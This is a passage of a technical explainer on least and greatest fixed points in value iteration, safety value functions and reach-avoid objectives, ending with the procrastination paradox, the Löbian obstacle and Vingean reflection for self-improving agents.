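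Suppose the best exit from an end component gives a 0.3 chance of reaching the goal, and no exit leads back. The equation then holds if every state in the component has the same value c, for any c from 0.3 to 1. An action that stays inside leads only to states with value c, so its value is c. No exit has a higher value, so the maximum is c. The true value is 0.3, because the agent has to leave the component to reach the goal.

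Surplus solutions also arise in processes without any choices. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a process moves between two states forever and never reaches its target.

According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), the least and greatest fixed points differ if and only if end components are present. The "only if" part matters most here, because an end component does not always add solutions. For example, if the agent's one attempt were certain to succeed, the equation would be V = max(V, 1), whose only solution among probabilities is 1.

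The surplus solutions disappear if we replace each end component with a single state that keeps only the exits. This does not change the highest probability of reaching the goal, because the agent can move between the states of the component with certainty before it leaves. In the waiting example, the equation becomes V = 0.5. If an end component has no exits, its value is 0.

Meggendorfer (2023) explains in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* that, for a process without choices, the equation has exactly one solution once the value is set to 0 in every state with no path to the target, and that a simple search of the graph finds these states.

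End components can also make the least fixed point the wrong choice. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) follows the common convention that a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. In its example, the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal is 0.6, but the least fixed point is 0 because the agent can circle in an end component forever at no cost. The theorem of Batz and colleagues still holds, but it concerns the costs the agent incurs whether or not it reaches the goal. To get 0.6, one must first remove the end component.

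### Knowing when to stop

Every iterate from below is a lower bound on the least fixed point. But the iteration usually takes infinitely many rounds to reach its limit, and a small change from one round to the next does not mean the limit is close.

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability 0.1, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise allows another attempt. The chance of eventual success, V, satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.8V, so it is 0.5. Suppose a program computes V by applying this equation repeatedly, starting from 0, and stops when a round adds less than 0.05. It stops after five rounds with a value of about 0.34. The fifth round adds about 0.04, but the later rounds would together add another 0.16.

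The error can be far larger. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of one in two million and the agent can always try again, it is certain to succeed eventually. Yet the first round adds less than a millionth, so a program with a tolerance of one millionth would stop there and report a chance of almost 0. The same problem arises with costs for the agent that pays r to move on. If r = 0.001, the computed cost after 100 rounds is at most 0.1, the cost of 100 moves, but the true cost is 2.

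Model checkers, programs that verify a system's behaviour, have long used such stopping rules. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that the rules work on most case studies but have also produced wrong results on real ones. Meggendorfer examines a related calculation, in which the popular model checker PRISM estimates how much time a process spends in each state in the long run. A similar stopping rule can make this estimate arbitrarily wrong in a model with only four states. Phalakarn and colleagues mention one rule that guarantees a given precision for the probability of reaching a goal, but they consider it too pessimistic to be practical.

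Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second iteration that starts from 1 and approaches the greatest fixed point from above. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. In the example with repeated attempts, the gap after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. After 14 rounds it is below 0.05, and the bounds are about 0.478 and 0.522.

The gap between the lower and upper sequences closes only if the least and greatest fixed points are the same. For V = max(V, 0.5), the lower sequence reaches 0.5 and the upper sequence stays at 1. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example in which two states keep each other's upper bound at 1, and calls the result a spurious fixpoint. Merging the end component into a single state lets the upper sequence converge to the true value.

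Expected rewards cause a further difficulty. They have no obvious upper limit such as 1, so a program first has to calculate a starting value that is certain to be high enough. Hartmanns and Kaminski found that these starting values are often so high that the iteration takes many rounds to converge.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives upper bounds during the iteration instead. It tracks the probability x that the agent has reached the goal within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still open. If the agent is always in the same state while the outcome is open, its chance of success is V = x + yV, so V = x/(1 − y). In the example with repeated attempts, this gives 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 after one step. With several open states, the lowest and highest values of x/(1 − y) are the bounds.

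When one player tries to reach the target and another tries to prevent it, merging end components is no longer safe, because the players may control different exits. Phalakarn and colleagues therefore calculate upper bounds along whole paths to the target. A path's limit is the lowest upper bound among its steps, and a state's new bound comes from the path with the highest limit. If no path leads from a loop to the target, the loop's bound falls to 0 immediately. In their experiments, this method ranged from about as fast as earlier methods to dozens of times faster.

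### Proving an upper bound

A single application of the operator can prove an upper bound on the least fixed point:

If T(u) ≤ u, then the least fixed point is at most u.

This rule is called Park induction. For a continuous operator, the proof starts from v₀ ≤ u. Monotonicity gives v₁ = Tv₀ ≤ Tu ≤ u, and repeating the step shows that every iterate, and therefore the limit, is at most u. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the rule also holds for monotone operators that are not continuous.

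To show that the agent with repeated attempts succeeds with probability at most 0.6, we calculate 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is below 0.6, so the bound holds. The rule also works when the equation has more than one solution. In the waiting example, max(0.7, 0.5) = 0.7, which proves that the chance of success is at most 0.7. This is correct, although the best possible bound is 0.5.

The corresponding rule for lower bounds fails, because u can satisfy u ≤ T(u) and still exceed the least fixed point. In the waiting example, 0.9 satisfies the inequality because max(0.9, 0.5) = 0.9, but the true chance is 0.5. The calculation gives 0.9 only because it assumes that waiting is already worth 0.9, so it proves nothing about what the agent will reach. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) explains that iteration from such an estimate converges to the least fixed point at or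 above it, which may be higher than the least fixed point overall.

The lower-bound rule can fail even if the process is certain to stop. One of their programs tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding 1 to a counter b on each tails and stopping at the first heads. The expected final count satisfies V(b) = b/2 + V(b + 1)/2, and the correct solution is b + 1. But b + 1 + 2ᵇ also solves the equation. If the counter starts at 0, the rule would give a lower bound of 2 on the expected count, which is actually 1. The surplus 2ᵇ grows as fast as the probability of continuing shrinks, as with the endless chain of positions under discounting.

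Hark and colleagues make the rule valid by adding conditions from probability theory. One of these limits how much the estimate is expected to change in a single step, which excludes the term 2ᵇ. They use their method to show that if a program simulates drawing coupons at random, one at a time, until it has all N different coupons, its expected running time is at least N(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N), or about 29.3 for ten coupons.

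In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the highest chance of reaching the goal by giving each state an estimate of that chance and a number of steps to the goal. Only actions that support the estimate may count towards the number of steps, which must be finite wherever the estimate is above 0. This ensures that a state has a positive estimate only if the agent can reach the goal from it.

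In the waiting example, only waiting supports an estimate of 0.9. The proof for 0.9 fails because waiting leads back to the same state, so the number of steps would have to be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number. The attempt supports an estimate of 0.5 and can reach the goal in one step, so the proof for 0.5 succeeds.

Chatterjee and colleagues added such proofs to the model checker Storm, and wrote and formally verified a separate program to check them. They used it to certify reference results for the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of test problems.

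Optimistic value iteration, an algorithm by Hartmanns and Kaminski, uses the upper-bound rule to decide when to stop. It first iterates from below until the values change little, then adds a small margin to get a candidate upper bound and applies the operator to it. If no value rises, the candidate is a proven bound. If the candidate fails, the algorithm resumes iterating from below with a stricter tolerance.

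With repeated attempts and a margin of 0.05, the lower value after five rounds is 0.34, so the candidate is 0.39. The operator raises the candidate to 0.41, so the test fails. After 12 rounds, the lower value is about 0.466 and the candidate is 0.516. The operator lowers the candidate to 0.513, which proves that the true chance lies between 0.466 and 0.513.

Hartmanns and Kaminski tested their optimistic method on 47 problems about probabilities and 47 about expected rewards, requiring a relative error of at most one in a million. Ordinary iteration from below gave some wrong answers, while the optimistic, interval and sound methods were correct wherever a reference result was available. In most cases, the optimistic method took less than 50 percent longer than ordinary iteration. For expected rewards, it was usually faster than the sound method and much faster than the interval method. For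 probabilities, none of these three methods was clearly fastest under the default settings, but when all three were run on the same simplified problems, the optimistic method was faster in all but six cases.

The optimistic method usually does not require removing end components, because the upper-bound rule applies to the least fixed point even when there are others. However, the method might never finish, for example if its candidates keep rising towards a higher fixed point, though this did not happen in any of the tests. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also tests guesses, but it guesses the value of a selected state and uses the result to tighten the lower or upper bound.

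### Kripke's theory of truth

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a least fixed point in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) to explain how a language can contain its own word for "true". At first, no sentence counts as true or untrue. Ordinary facts then settle sentences such as "snow is white". Once a sentence counts as true, the sentence that calls it true also counts as true, and so on. Later stages add verdicts but never reverse earlier ones. The process ends at a least fixed point, where further stages add nothing.

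The sentence "this sentence is true" never receives a truth value in this process, because it would need to have one already. It is true in some other fixed points and false in others. Similarly, if an agent can only wait in some state, the equation for that state's value is V = V, which holds for every value.

The two theories order their candidates differently. Kripke's order puts "undecided" below both "true" and "false", so his least fixed point contains the fewest verdicts. For the probability of reaching a goal, the lowest value is 0, which is itself a verdict that the agent will not reach the goal. In Kripke's theory, "this sentence is false" is undecided in every fixed point, while the corresponding equation v = 1 − v has no solution if v must be 0 or 1. But Kripke's order has no greatest fixed point, because "this sentence is true" is true in some fixed points and false in others,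 and it cannot be both in one.

Kripke's process also has to continue beyond the finite stages. In an infinite list where the first sentence is "snow is white" and each later sentence calls the one before it true, every sentence becomes true at some finite stage. But "every sentence on this list is true" does not, because no finite stage makes all of them true. Continuity fails here for the same reason it fails for the agent that can choose any delay before paying.

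The justification for choosing the least fixed point also differs. The equation for the probability of reaching a goal is a derived recursion, so Batz and colleagues can prove that its least solution is the right one. Truth has no agreed prior definition against which to test a fixed point, so the choice needs a philosophical argument, and Kripke considered other fixed points also worth studying.

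## Greatest fixed points: safety and goals that must hold forever

An agent that has to reach a goal can prove its success in finitely many steps by getting there. If an agent must never fall off a cliff, a finite run can show that it failed but not that it succeeded, because it may still fall later. If higher values mean safer states, the correct value of such an objective is the greatest fixed point, and the iteration that finds it starts from the highest possible values and lowers them.

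### The safety value

Suppose each state s has a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative if the agent has failed there and otherwise measures how far it is from failing, such as its distance from the cliff edge. The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the agent will ever have if it starts there and acts as well as it can. In a world without chance, it satisfies

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) )

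where s′ is the state to which action a leads.

Suppose an agent moves among four states. The dock has a margin of 2, and the agent can only stay there. The bridge has a margin of 5 and leads to the dock or the slope. The slope has a margin of 4 and leads only to the pit, which has a margin of −1 and no way out. The table shows the values obtained by starting from the margins and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation.

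| Round | Dock | Bridge | Slope | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

A third round changes nothing. After n rounds, each value is the highest minimum margin the agent can secure over the present and the next n steps. The bridge's value drops to 4 when the calculation includes the slope, and to 2 when it includes the pit behind the slope.

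The equation has many other solutions. If all four values are −10, the minimum of any margin and −10 is −10, so the equation holds at every state. The equation alone therefore doesn't rule out that every state is unsafe. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) limit the margins to between −L and L and point out that every constant below −L is a fixed point.

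In the example, the dock can have any value d up to 2 and the pit any value p up to −1. The slope then has the value p, and the bridge has the larger of d and p. Some of these solutions lead to bad decisions. If d = −5 and p = −1, a greedy policy goes from the bridge to the slope because −1 is greater than −5, and the agent ends up in the pit when it could have stayed safe at the dock.

The true value is the greatest solution of the equation. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and let W be any solution. In every state, W is at most the margin, and some action leads to a state where W is at least as high. If the agent always takes such an action, W never falls along its path, so the margin never falls below W's value at the starting state. W therefore gives, for each state, a margin that the agent can guarantee from there. The true value is the highest margin the agent can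 guarantee, so no solution exceeds it, and it is itself a solution.

Iteration reaches this solution from any starting point at or above the true values, but from a lower one it can get stuck below them. If an engineer starts from the solution for a similar system in which the dock was worth 1, the dock's value stays at 1. Akametalu and colleagues count this as a drawback of the equation, since reusing an old solution would otherwise save time.

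Stopping early is also riskier here than it was for reaching a goal, because iteration from above overstates safety, while iteration from below understates the chance of success. A negative value is reliable in any round, since it means the agent cannot avoid failing within that many steps, but a positive value is reliable only once the values have stopped changing.

With infinitely many actions, even the limit can be wrong, as it was for the agent that could choose any delay before paying. If an agent must eventually fall but can choose any finite number of steps before it does, its starting state still looks safe after every round, and therefore in the limit.

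Whether the intended value is the greatest or the least solution depends on the sign convention, as it does with rewards and costs. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that is positive when a robot is unsafe, so its equation has a maximum where this one has a minimum, and the intended value is the least solution.

### Coinduction

Often we only need to know which states are safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy keeps the agent out of failure forever, whatever disturbances occur. In the example, the kernel consists of the dock and the bridge. If a gust of wind could push the agent from the bridge onto the slope no matter what the agent did, only the dock would remain in the kernel.

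For any set of states X, let F(X) be the set of states that have a non-negative margin and an action that leads into X under every disturbance. The viability kernel is the greatest fixed point of F under inclusion. The empty set is also a fixed point, but choosing it would mean that no state counts as safe.

To prove that a set X is safe, we only need to check a single step:

If X ⊆ F(X), then X is contained in the greatest fixed point.

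This method is called coinduction. From any state in X, the agent has an action that keeps it in X, so by always choosing such an action it can stay in X forever. The rule also follows directly from the proof of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The set {dock, bridge} passes the check, but {bridge, slope} fails because the slope leads only to the pit.

The rule also works for numbers. If u ≤ T(u), then u is at most the greatest fixed point. For example, let u be 1 at the dock and the bridge and −3 at the slope and the pit. Applying T once returns the same numbers, which proves that an agent starting at the bridge can keep a margin of at least 1.

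The same inequality proved nothing about the agent that could wait or make one attempt at a goal, because an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal. An agent that only has to stay safe can succeed by repeating a cycle of states forever, provided that every state in the cycle is safe.

The condition has to hold in every state of X, which is hard to ensure when X is infinite. Engineers often train a neural network as a barrier function, whose values mark out a set that the agent should be able to stay in. Chen and colleagues point out that training usually enforces the condition only at sampled states, so a guarantee requires further verification.

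### The discounted safety equation

The safety operator is not a contraction, since a contraction has only one fixed point. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where a program improves a rough estimate of the value function step by step and needs a single target. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed what is now the usual repair. In the form that Rao and colleagues use, but without disturbances, it reads

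V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) )

with γ below 1. If γ is again the probability that the episode continues, the first term covers the case where it ends now and only the present margin counts.

The contraction argument for ordinary discounting also applies here. Taking the minimum with the same margin cannot increase the difference between two candidates, and the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s) is the same for both. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, so by Banach's theorem the equation has exactly one bounded solution. The constant −10 is no longer a solution, because each margin now raises its state's value.

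But discounting changes the value. With γ = 0.9, the slope's value is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5 instead of −1, and the bridge's is 2.3 instead of 2. The discounted value mixes in the present margin, which is never below the true safety value, so any error makes a state look safer than it is.

Discounting can also make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a long slope leads to the pit, with a margin of 4 at every step. A state k steps from the pit has a discounted value of 4 − 5γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive at three or more steps from the pit, although the agent is certain to fall. With γ = 0.99, it is positive at 23 or more steps. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value in every state, so the limit is the greatest undiscounted solution. But the contraction also weakens, so iteration needs more rounds.

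Akametalu and colleagues had already proposed another discounted version in 2018. They subtract the upper limit L from every margin, which makes all the values zero or negative, and then discount the results. Multiplying later margins by γ without this step would reduce a safe margin of 5 towards 0, making distant safe states look worse than near ones. Their version gives distant dangers less weight, as intended, but it can also make a doomed state look safe.

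El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the simpler form. Applied to safety in discrete steps, it is

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), γ max over a of V(s′) )

This operator is a contraction by the same argument. Multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign, so a state from which the agent must fail always has a negative value. The next table compares the three versions for γ = 0.9 and, where it matters, L = 5. The last row shows a state on the long slope, three steps from the pit.

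| State | True value | Averaged with the margin | Measured from L | Multiplied by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bridge | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Slope | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Pit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Three steps away | −1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.73 |

Only the last version gets every sign right. But it gives the value 0 to every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, because later margins shrink towards 0, so the value no longer shows how safe such a state is. A doomed state's value also approaches 0 as the danger gets further away. At 66 steps from the pit, it is about −0.001, which a small error in a learned value function could hide.

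El-Hajj and colleagues prove their results for reaching a target and say that avoiding one is analogous. They tested the avoidance version on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The boundary between safe and unsafe states closely matched the one in a reference solution without discounting, but the values differed. They leave open whether learning with a neural network always converges to the operator's fixed point.

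### Looking further ahead

Chen and colleagues obtain a single solution in another way, for an agent that follows a fixed policy. Their method takes the worst margin over n steps of a run, where n is random with an average of 1/(1 − λ). With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current estimate for the state after those steps. Otherwise it leaves out everything later. The solution is unique because the operator shrinks differences between estimates by a factor equal to the average of δⁿ, which is below 1 whenever δ is.

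If λ and δ are both 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the usual equation with γ = 0.99. The solution is also more accurate. At 23 steps from the pit on the long slope, the new equation gives −0.88 and the usual one gives 0.03. The new value stays negative up to 81 steps from the pit, compared with 22 for the usual one. Chen and colleagues prove that their solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, with δ held fixed. Greater accuracy then no longer reduces stability, but the method needs longer runs to learn from.

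Researchers tested the new method on a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware. One measure was the warning time before a failure, as a share of the longest possible warning. In simulation, the new method averaged between 98 and almost 100 percent on three tasks, compared with about 22 percent for the usual discounted equation. On the real robot, it averaged 81 percent when people pushed the robot and 74 percent when they threw balls at it, compared with 62 and 14 percent for the discounted equation.

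Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the slow spread of information when each update looks only one step ahead. Their experiments support this only in part. When λ = 0, their equation is the usual discounted equation with γ = δ, and it performed about as badly, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from slow learning and how much from the altered solution. Looking further ahead also did not always help. When people pushed the real robot, an average horizon of two steps gave slightly longer warnings than one of 100, possibly because the robot's sensors were noisy. The simulation results also depend on labels that treat a robot as permanently safe if it was safe at the end of its run.

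*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids discounting, but only for safety over a fixed period. The method divides the period into time slices and works backwards from the end, where the value is the margin. In each slice, the unknown value depends partly on itself and partly on the slice after it, which the program has already solved. The known part rules out the surplus solutions. With equal weights, for example, a value of −10 at the dock fails because it would have to equal 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4. Lee and colleagues prove that each slice has one solution and that the result converges to the undiscounted value as the steps in time and space shrink. In their tests, which included a 40-dimensional system, the method was competitive with neural networks trained directly on the underlying differential equation, and less sensitive to the learning rate.

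Most agents also have a task to complete. Rao and colleagues use the safety value to cap the task value, so an agent gains nothing from reward beyond that cap. The equation for each value has exactly one solution if the other value is held fixed. But the safety value is computed for the agent's own policy, which depends on the capped task value. A tiny change in one value can switch the agent to a different action and make the other value jump, so the combined operator need not be a contraction.

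Their remedy is to learn the safety value quickly and the task value slowly. For finitely many states, and under assumptions that include a sufficiently large scale for the margins, they prove that learning converges to the best task performance among safe policies. They also tested a neural-network version, which the proof doesn't cover, in 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that disturbed the agent. Its average safety-violation score was at most 0.03 in every task, and it earned the highest reward in six. In four others, the methods that earned more reward also had higher violation scores. In the last, the difference in reward was less than one point in 1,000.

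### Several objectives at once

A greatest fixed point can also be the right answer when rewards or costs are discounted. Suppose an agent wants to minimize both the money and the time it spends, and nobody has decided how to weigh one against the other. Different policies then achieve a set of values, with no single best one. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, study this set for problems with finitely many states and actions. Each member is a value function that gives the expected discounted costs of one policy from every state. Policies may choose actions at random and may change over time, and the set includes the value functions of bad policies as well as good ones.

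The set of all policies' values satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. Combining every rule for the first action with every member of the set, as what follows that action, gives back the same set. The empty set also satisfies the equation, because it has no members to follow the first action. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the set of all policies' values is the largest fixed point and note that the empty set is the smallest.

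The proof unrolls the equation. If v belongs to a fixed point, it is the value of applying a first rule and then continuing with some v₁ in the same fixed point. In turn, v₁ is the value of applying a second rule and continuing with some v₂, and so on. Together the rules form a policy. After k steps, the remainder is γᵏ times a bounded number. This product approaches zero as k grows, so v is the value of that policy. As in coinduction, it is enough that every value in the set can be continued with another value in the set.

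For example, suppose there is one state, the discount factor is 1/2, and at each step the agent spends either 1 unit of money or 1 unit of time. The two discounted totals always add up to 2, so the correct set is the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), including both ends. There are exactly five fixed points: the full segment, the segment without its first end, the segment without its second end, the segment without both ends, and the empty set. Removing an end leaves out the policy that always spends the same resource. The single-objective Bellman equation has only one bounded solution here, and the extra solutions appear only because the unknown is now a set.

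Feinstein and colleagues also explain why the members have to be whole functions. In an example with two states, A and B, one policy incurs only the first cost from every state and another incurs only the second. No policy of the kind they study achieves the first policy's costs from A and the second policy's costs from B, because runs from A and B can arrive in the same state at the same time, where the agent would have to incur only the first cost in one run and only the second in the other. The sets of costs achievable from each state separately do satisfy a recursion, but their members cannot be combined freely.

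### Reaching a goal again and again

Some objectives require both a least and a greatest fixed point. If an agent must reach a goal and be able to stay safe afterwards, we can first calculate the viability kernel as a greatest fixed point, then calculate the states from which the agent can reach a goal inside the kernel as a least fixed point. If the goal in the first example were the slope, the agent could reach it from the bridge but could not stay safe afterwards, because the slope is outside the kernel.

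The requirement to visit a charging station again and again, which came up earlier as an example of linear temporal logic, cannot be split up in this way. After each visit, the robot must be able to reach a charger in finitely many steps, and this must remain true forever. Let G be the set of goal states, and let Pre(X) be the set of states from which some action leads into X. Writing μ for a least fixed point and ν for a greatest one, the states from which the robot can succeed are

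νX μY [ (G ∩ Pre(X)) ∪ Pre(Y) ]

For a given X, the inner fixed point Y contains the states from which the robot can reach, in finitely many steps, a goal state with an action that leads into X. The outer fixed point then requires X to equal this Y, so after each visit to a goal state the robot can reach another.

Suppose a robot can move from the charger only to the hall. From the hall, it can go to the charger or a spare outlet. From the outlet, it can go only to the cellar, which it can never leave. The charger and the outlet are the goal states. The calculation starts with all four states in X and, in each round, solves the inner fixed point starting from the empty set.

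| Round | X before | Goal states with an action into X | X after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four states | charger, outlet | charger, hall, outlet |
| 2 | charger, hall, outlet | charger | charger, hall |
| 3 | charger, hall | charger | charger, hall |

The first round removes the cellar because the robot cannot reach any goal from there. The second removes the outlet, where the robot can recharge once but never again. The robot can therefore keep recharging forever if it starts at the charger or in the hall.

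If actions have random results, the inner part must change. Suppose the door from the hall to the charger jams half the time and leaves the robot in the hall. A robot that keeps trying will get through with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it. If Pre(Y) required an action that was certain to lead into Y, the answer would exclude the hall. With finitely many states, the right condition is that some action is certain to keep the robot in X and has a positive chance of leading into Y.

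Without chance, swapping the two fixed points gives

μY νX [ (G ∩ Pre(X)) ∪ Pre(Y) ]

Swapping the fixed points changes the formula's meaning, even though the expression in brackets stays the same. The outer least fixed point now starts with Y empty, and the inner greatest fixed point is then the largest set of goal states in which the robot can remain forever. This set is empty, because the charger leads only to the hall and the outlet only to the cellar. Y therefore stays empty, so under the swapped formula the robot cannot succeed from any state. The swapped formula requires the robot to stay in the goal states from some point on, so it can spend only finitely many steps away from them in total, whereas the original formula restarts the count of steps to the next goal after every visit.

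On some graphs, the two formulas give the same result. If the robot could stay at the charger, for example, both would give the charger and the hall.

Using the same kind of fixed point twice doesn't work either, because the expression then reduces to X = Pre(X), which only requires that the robot can always make another move. The least solution is the empty set, because there is no last step to work back from. The greatest solution contains all four states, including the cellar, where the robot can move forever without ever recharging.

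## The procrastination paradox

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it runs the same program, which either presses the button or waits. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* how such an agent might never press the button. It reasons that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button will be pressed, so waiting is safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent waits forever.

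They call this the procrastination paradox. To write it as a recursion, treat the agent at each step as a separate agent. Let A(i) be 1 if agent i presses and 0 if it waits, and let B(i) be 1 if agent i or any later agent presses. Then

B(i) = A(i) or B(i + 1)

where "or" gives 1 if at least one of the two is 1. If nobody ever presses, this becomes B(i) = B(i + 1), which has two solutions, 0 at every step and 1 at every step. The true one is 0, the least solution. The agent relies on the other, in which the only support for each claim that a press will come is the same claim one step later. The agent that had one attempt at a goal made the same mistake if it estimated its chance of success at 0.9 because waiting was already worth 0.9.

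### The logical version

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a default action and a separate program, the suggester, that can propose something else. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a formal proof that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default. It checks the proof in some theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In the button case the default is to press, which is worth 1. A proof that waiting is worth at least as much needs four premises:

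1. Waiting is worth whatever the next agent's action is worth.
2. The next agent's default is also to press, which is still worth 1.
3. The next agent departs from its default only if it has a proof, in its own theory T′, that the other action is at least as good.
4. Whatever T′ proves is true.

By the third and fourth premises, the next agent's action is at least as good as pressing, so it is worth at least 1. Waiting now is therefore also worth at least 1. If T and T′ are the same theory, every later agent can use the same proof to justify waiting, and nobody presses.

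The first three premises describe the set-up correctly. But if the next agent also waits, the first premise defines the value of waiting as itself, giving the equation v = v. Only the fourth premise leads to the answer 1.

T cannot safely prove that premise about itself. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the premise becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to T being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, which is stronger, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. So if T proves the premise for the statement "waiting is at least as good as pressing", it also proves that statement, without using any fact about the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would also prove that no action is worse than the new default.

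If both theories are ZFC and ZFC is consistent, the fourth premise has no proof, so the agent presses the button. But the missing proof also stops the agent from justifying harmless changes to its own program, because it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares describe this limitation, the Löbian obstacle, as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC.

### How much trust is safe?

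An agent that improves itself has to trust its successors to some extent. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. It cannot predict everything they will do, so it has to rely on how they reason.

One proposal uses a finite sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that the one before it proves only true statements. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, which allows seven rewrites. In the button case, the agent can wait at most seven times, because an agent with T₀ has no earlier theory to trust and must press the button.

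An infinite chain would remove this limit. In such a chain, T₀ proves that T₁ is sound (proves only true statements), T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the theories are theories of arithmetic, every one of them has only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and also extra elements greater than all of them.

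Such a theory can prove that a press happens at some step and also prove, for each of steps 0, 1, 2, ..., that no press happens then. These results are consistent because the press can happen at one of the extra elements, which an agent that counts steps never reaches. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that theories in a chain of this kind can be consistent but are unsound.

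Fallenstein builds a different chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Theory Tₙ consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus an axiom stating that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check confirms the condition for any particular n. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and every theory in this chain is sound.

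Consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", if a computation can determine whether the world exists at any given time. If the goal fails, it fails at a definite time, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove this by running the computation. If Tₙ₊₁ also proved that the goal would never fail, it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent that uses Tₙ can trust its successor's proofs about this goal, and the same is true of every later agent.

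The argument doesn't work for the button. If nobody ever presses it, no step of a computation can establish that nobody will, so a consistent theory can wrongly prove that someone will. Safety goals correspond to greatest fixed points, and agents can hand them on forever, whereas a goal that must be reached corresponds to a least fixed point and requires one of the agents to act.

A workshop report, also called *Vingean Reflection*, compares several of these proposals. In it, "Marcello's waterfall", named after Marcello Herreshoff, is the chain in which each theory proves the next one sound, and the "consistency waterfall" is the modified version. The table shows how the approaches fare.

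| Approach | Rewrites it can justify | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that trusts itself | any, because it is inconsistent | the agent may never press |
| ZFC | none by this argument | the agent presses at once |
| Seven theories above ZFC | seven | the agent presses after at most seven delays |
| Marcello's waterfall | an unlimited number | the agent may never press |
| Consistency waterfall | an unlimited number, for goals such as not destroying the world | the agent presses |

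Model polymorphism, another proposal in the report, also avoids both the obstacle and the paradox, but its agents trust an exact copy of themselves with only some of their goals. Agents in either waterfall cannot trust an exact copy at all, so they have to modify themselves at every step. According to the report, agents in most of the designs have a similar problem trusting their past selves, and cannot rely today on a theorem they wrote in a notebook last week.

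The problem persists when probabilities replace proofs. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that it procrastinates in almost the same way. Reflective oracles make the probabilistic case easier to examine.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines it for programs that output 0 or 1 and may use random bits. A question consists of a program, an input and a threshold p. If the program always halts, the oracle answers 1 when the probability of output 1 is above p, and 0 when it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability.

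Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can then treat the probability of output 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, as long as it uses the same number for every threshold.

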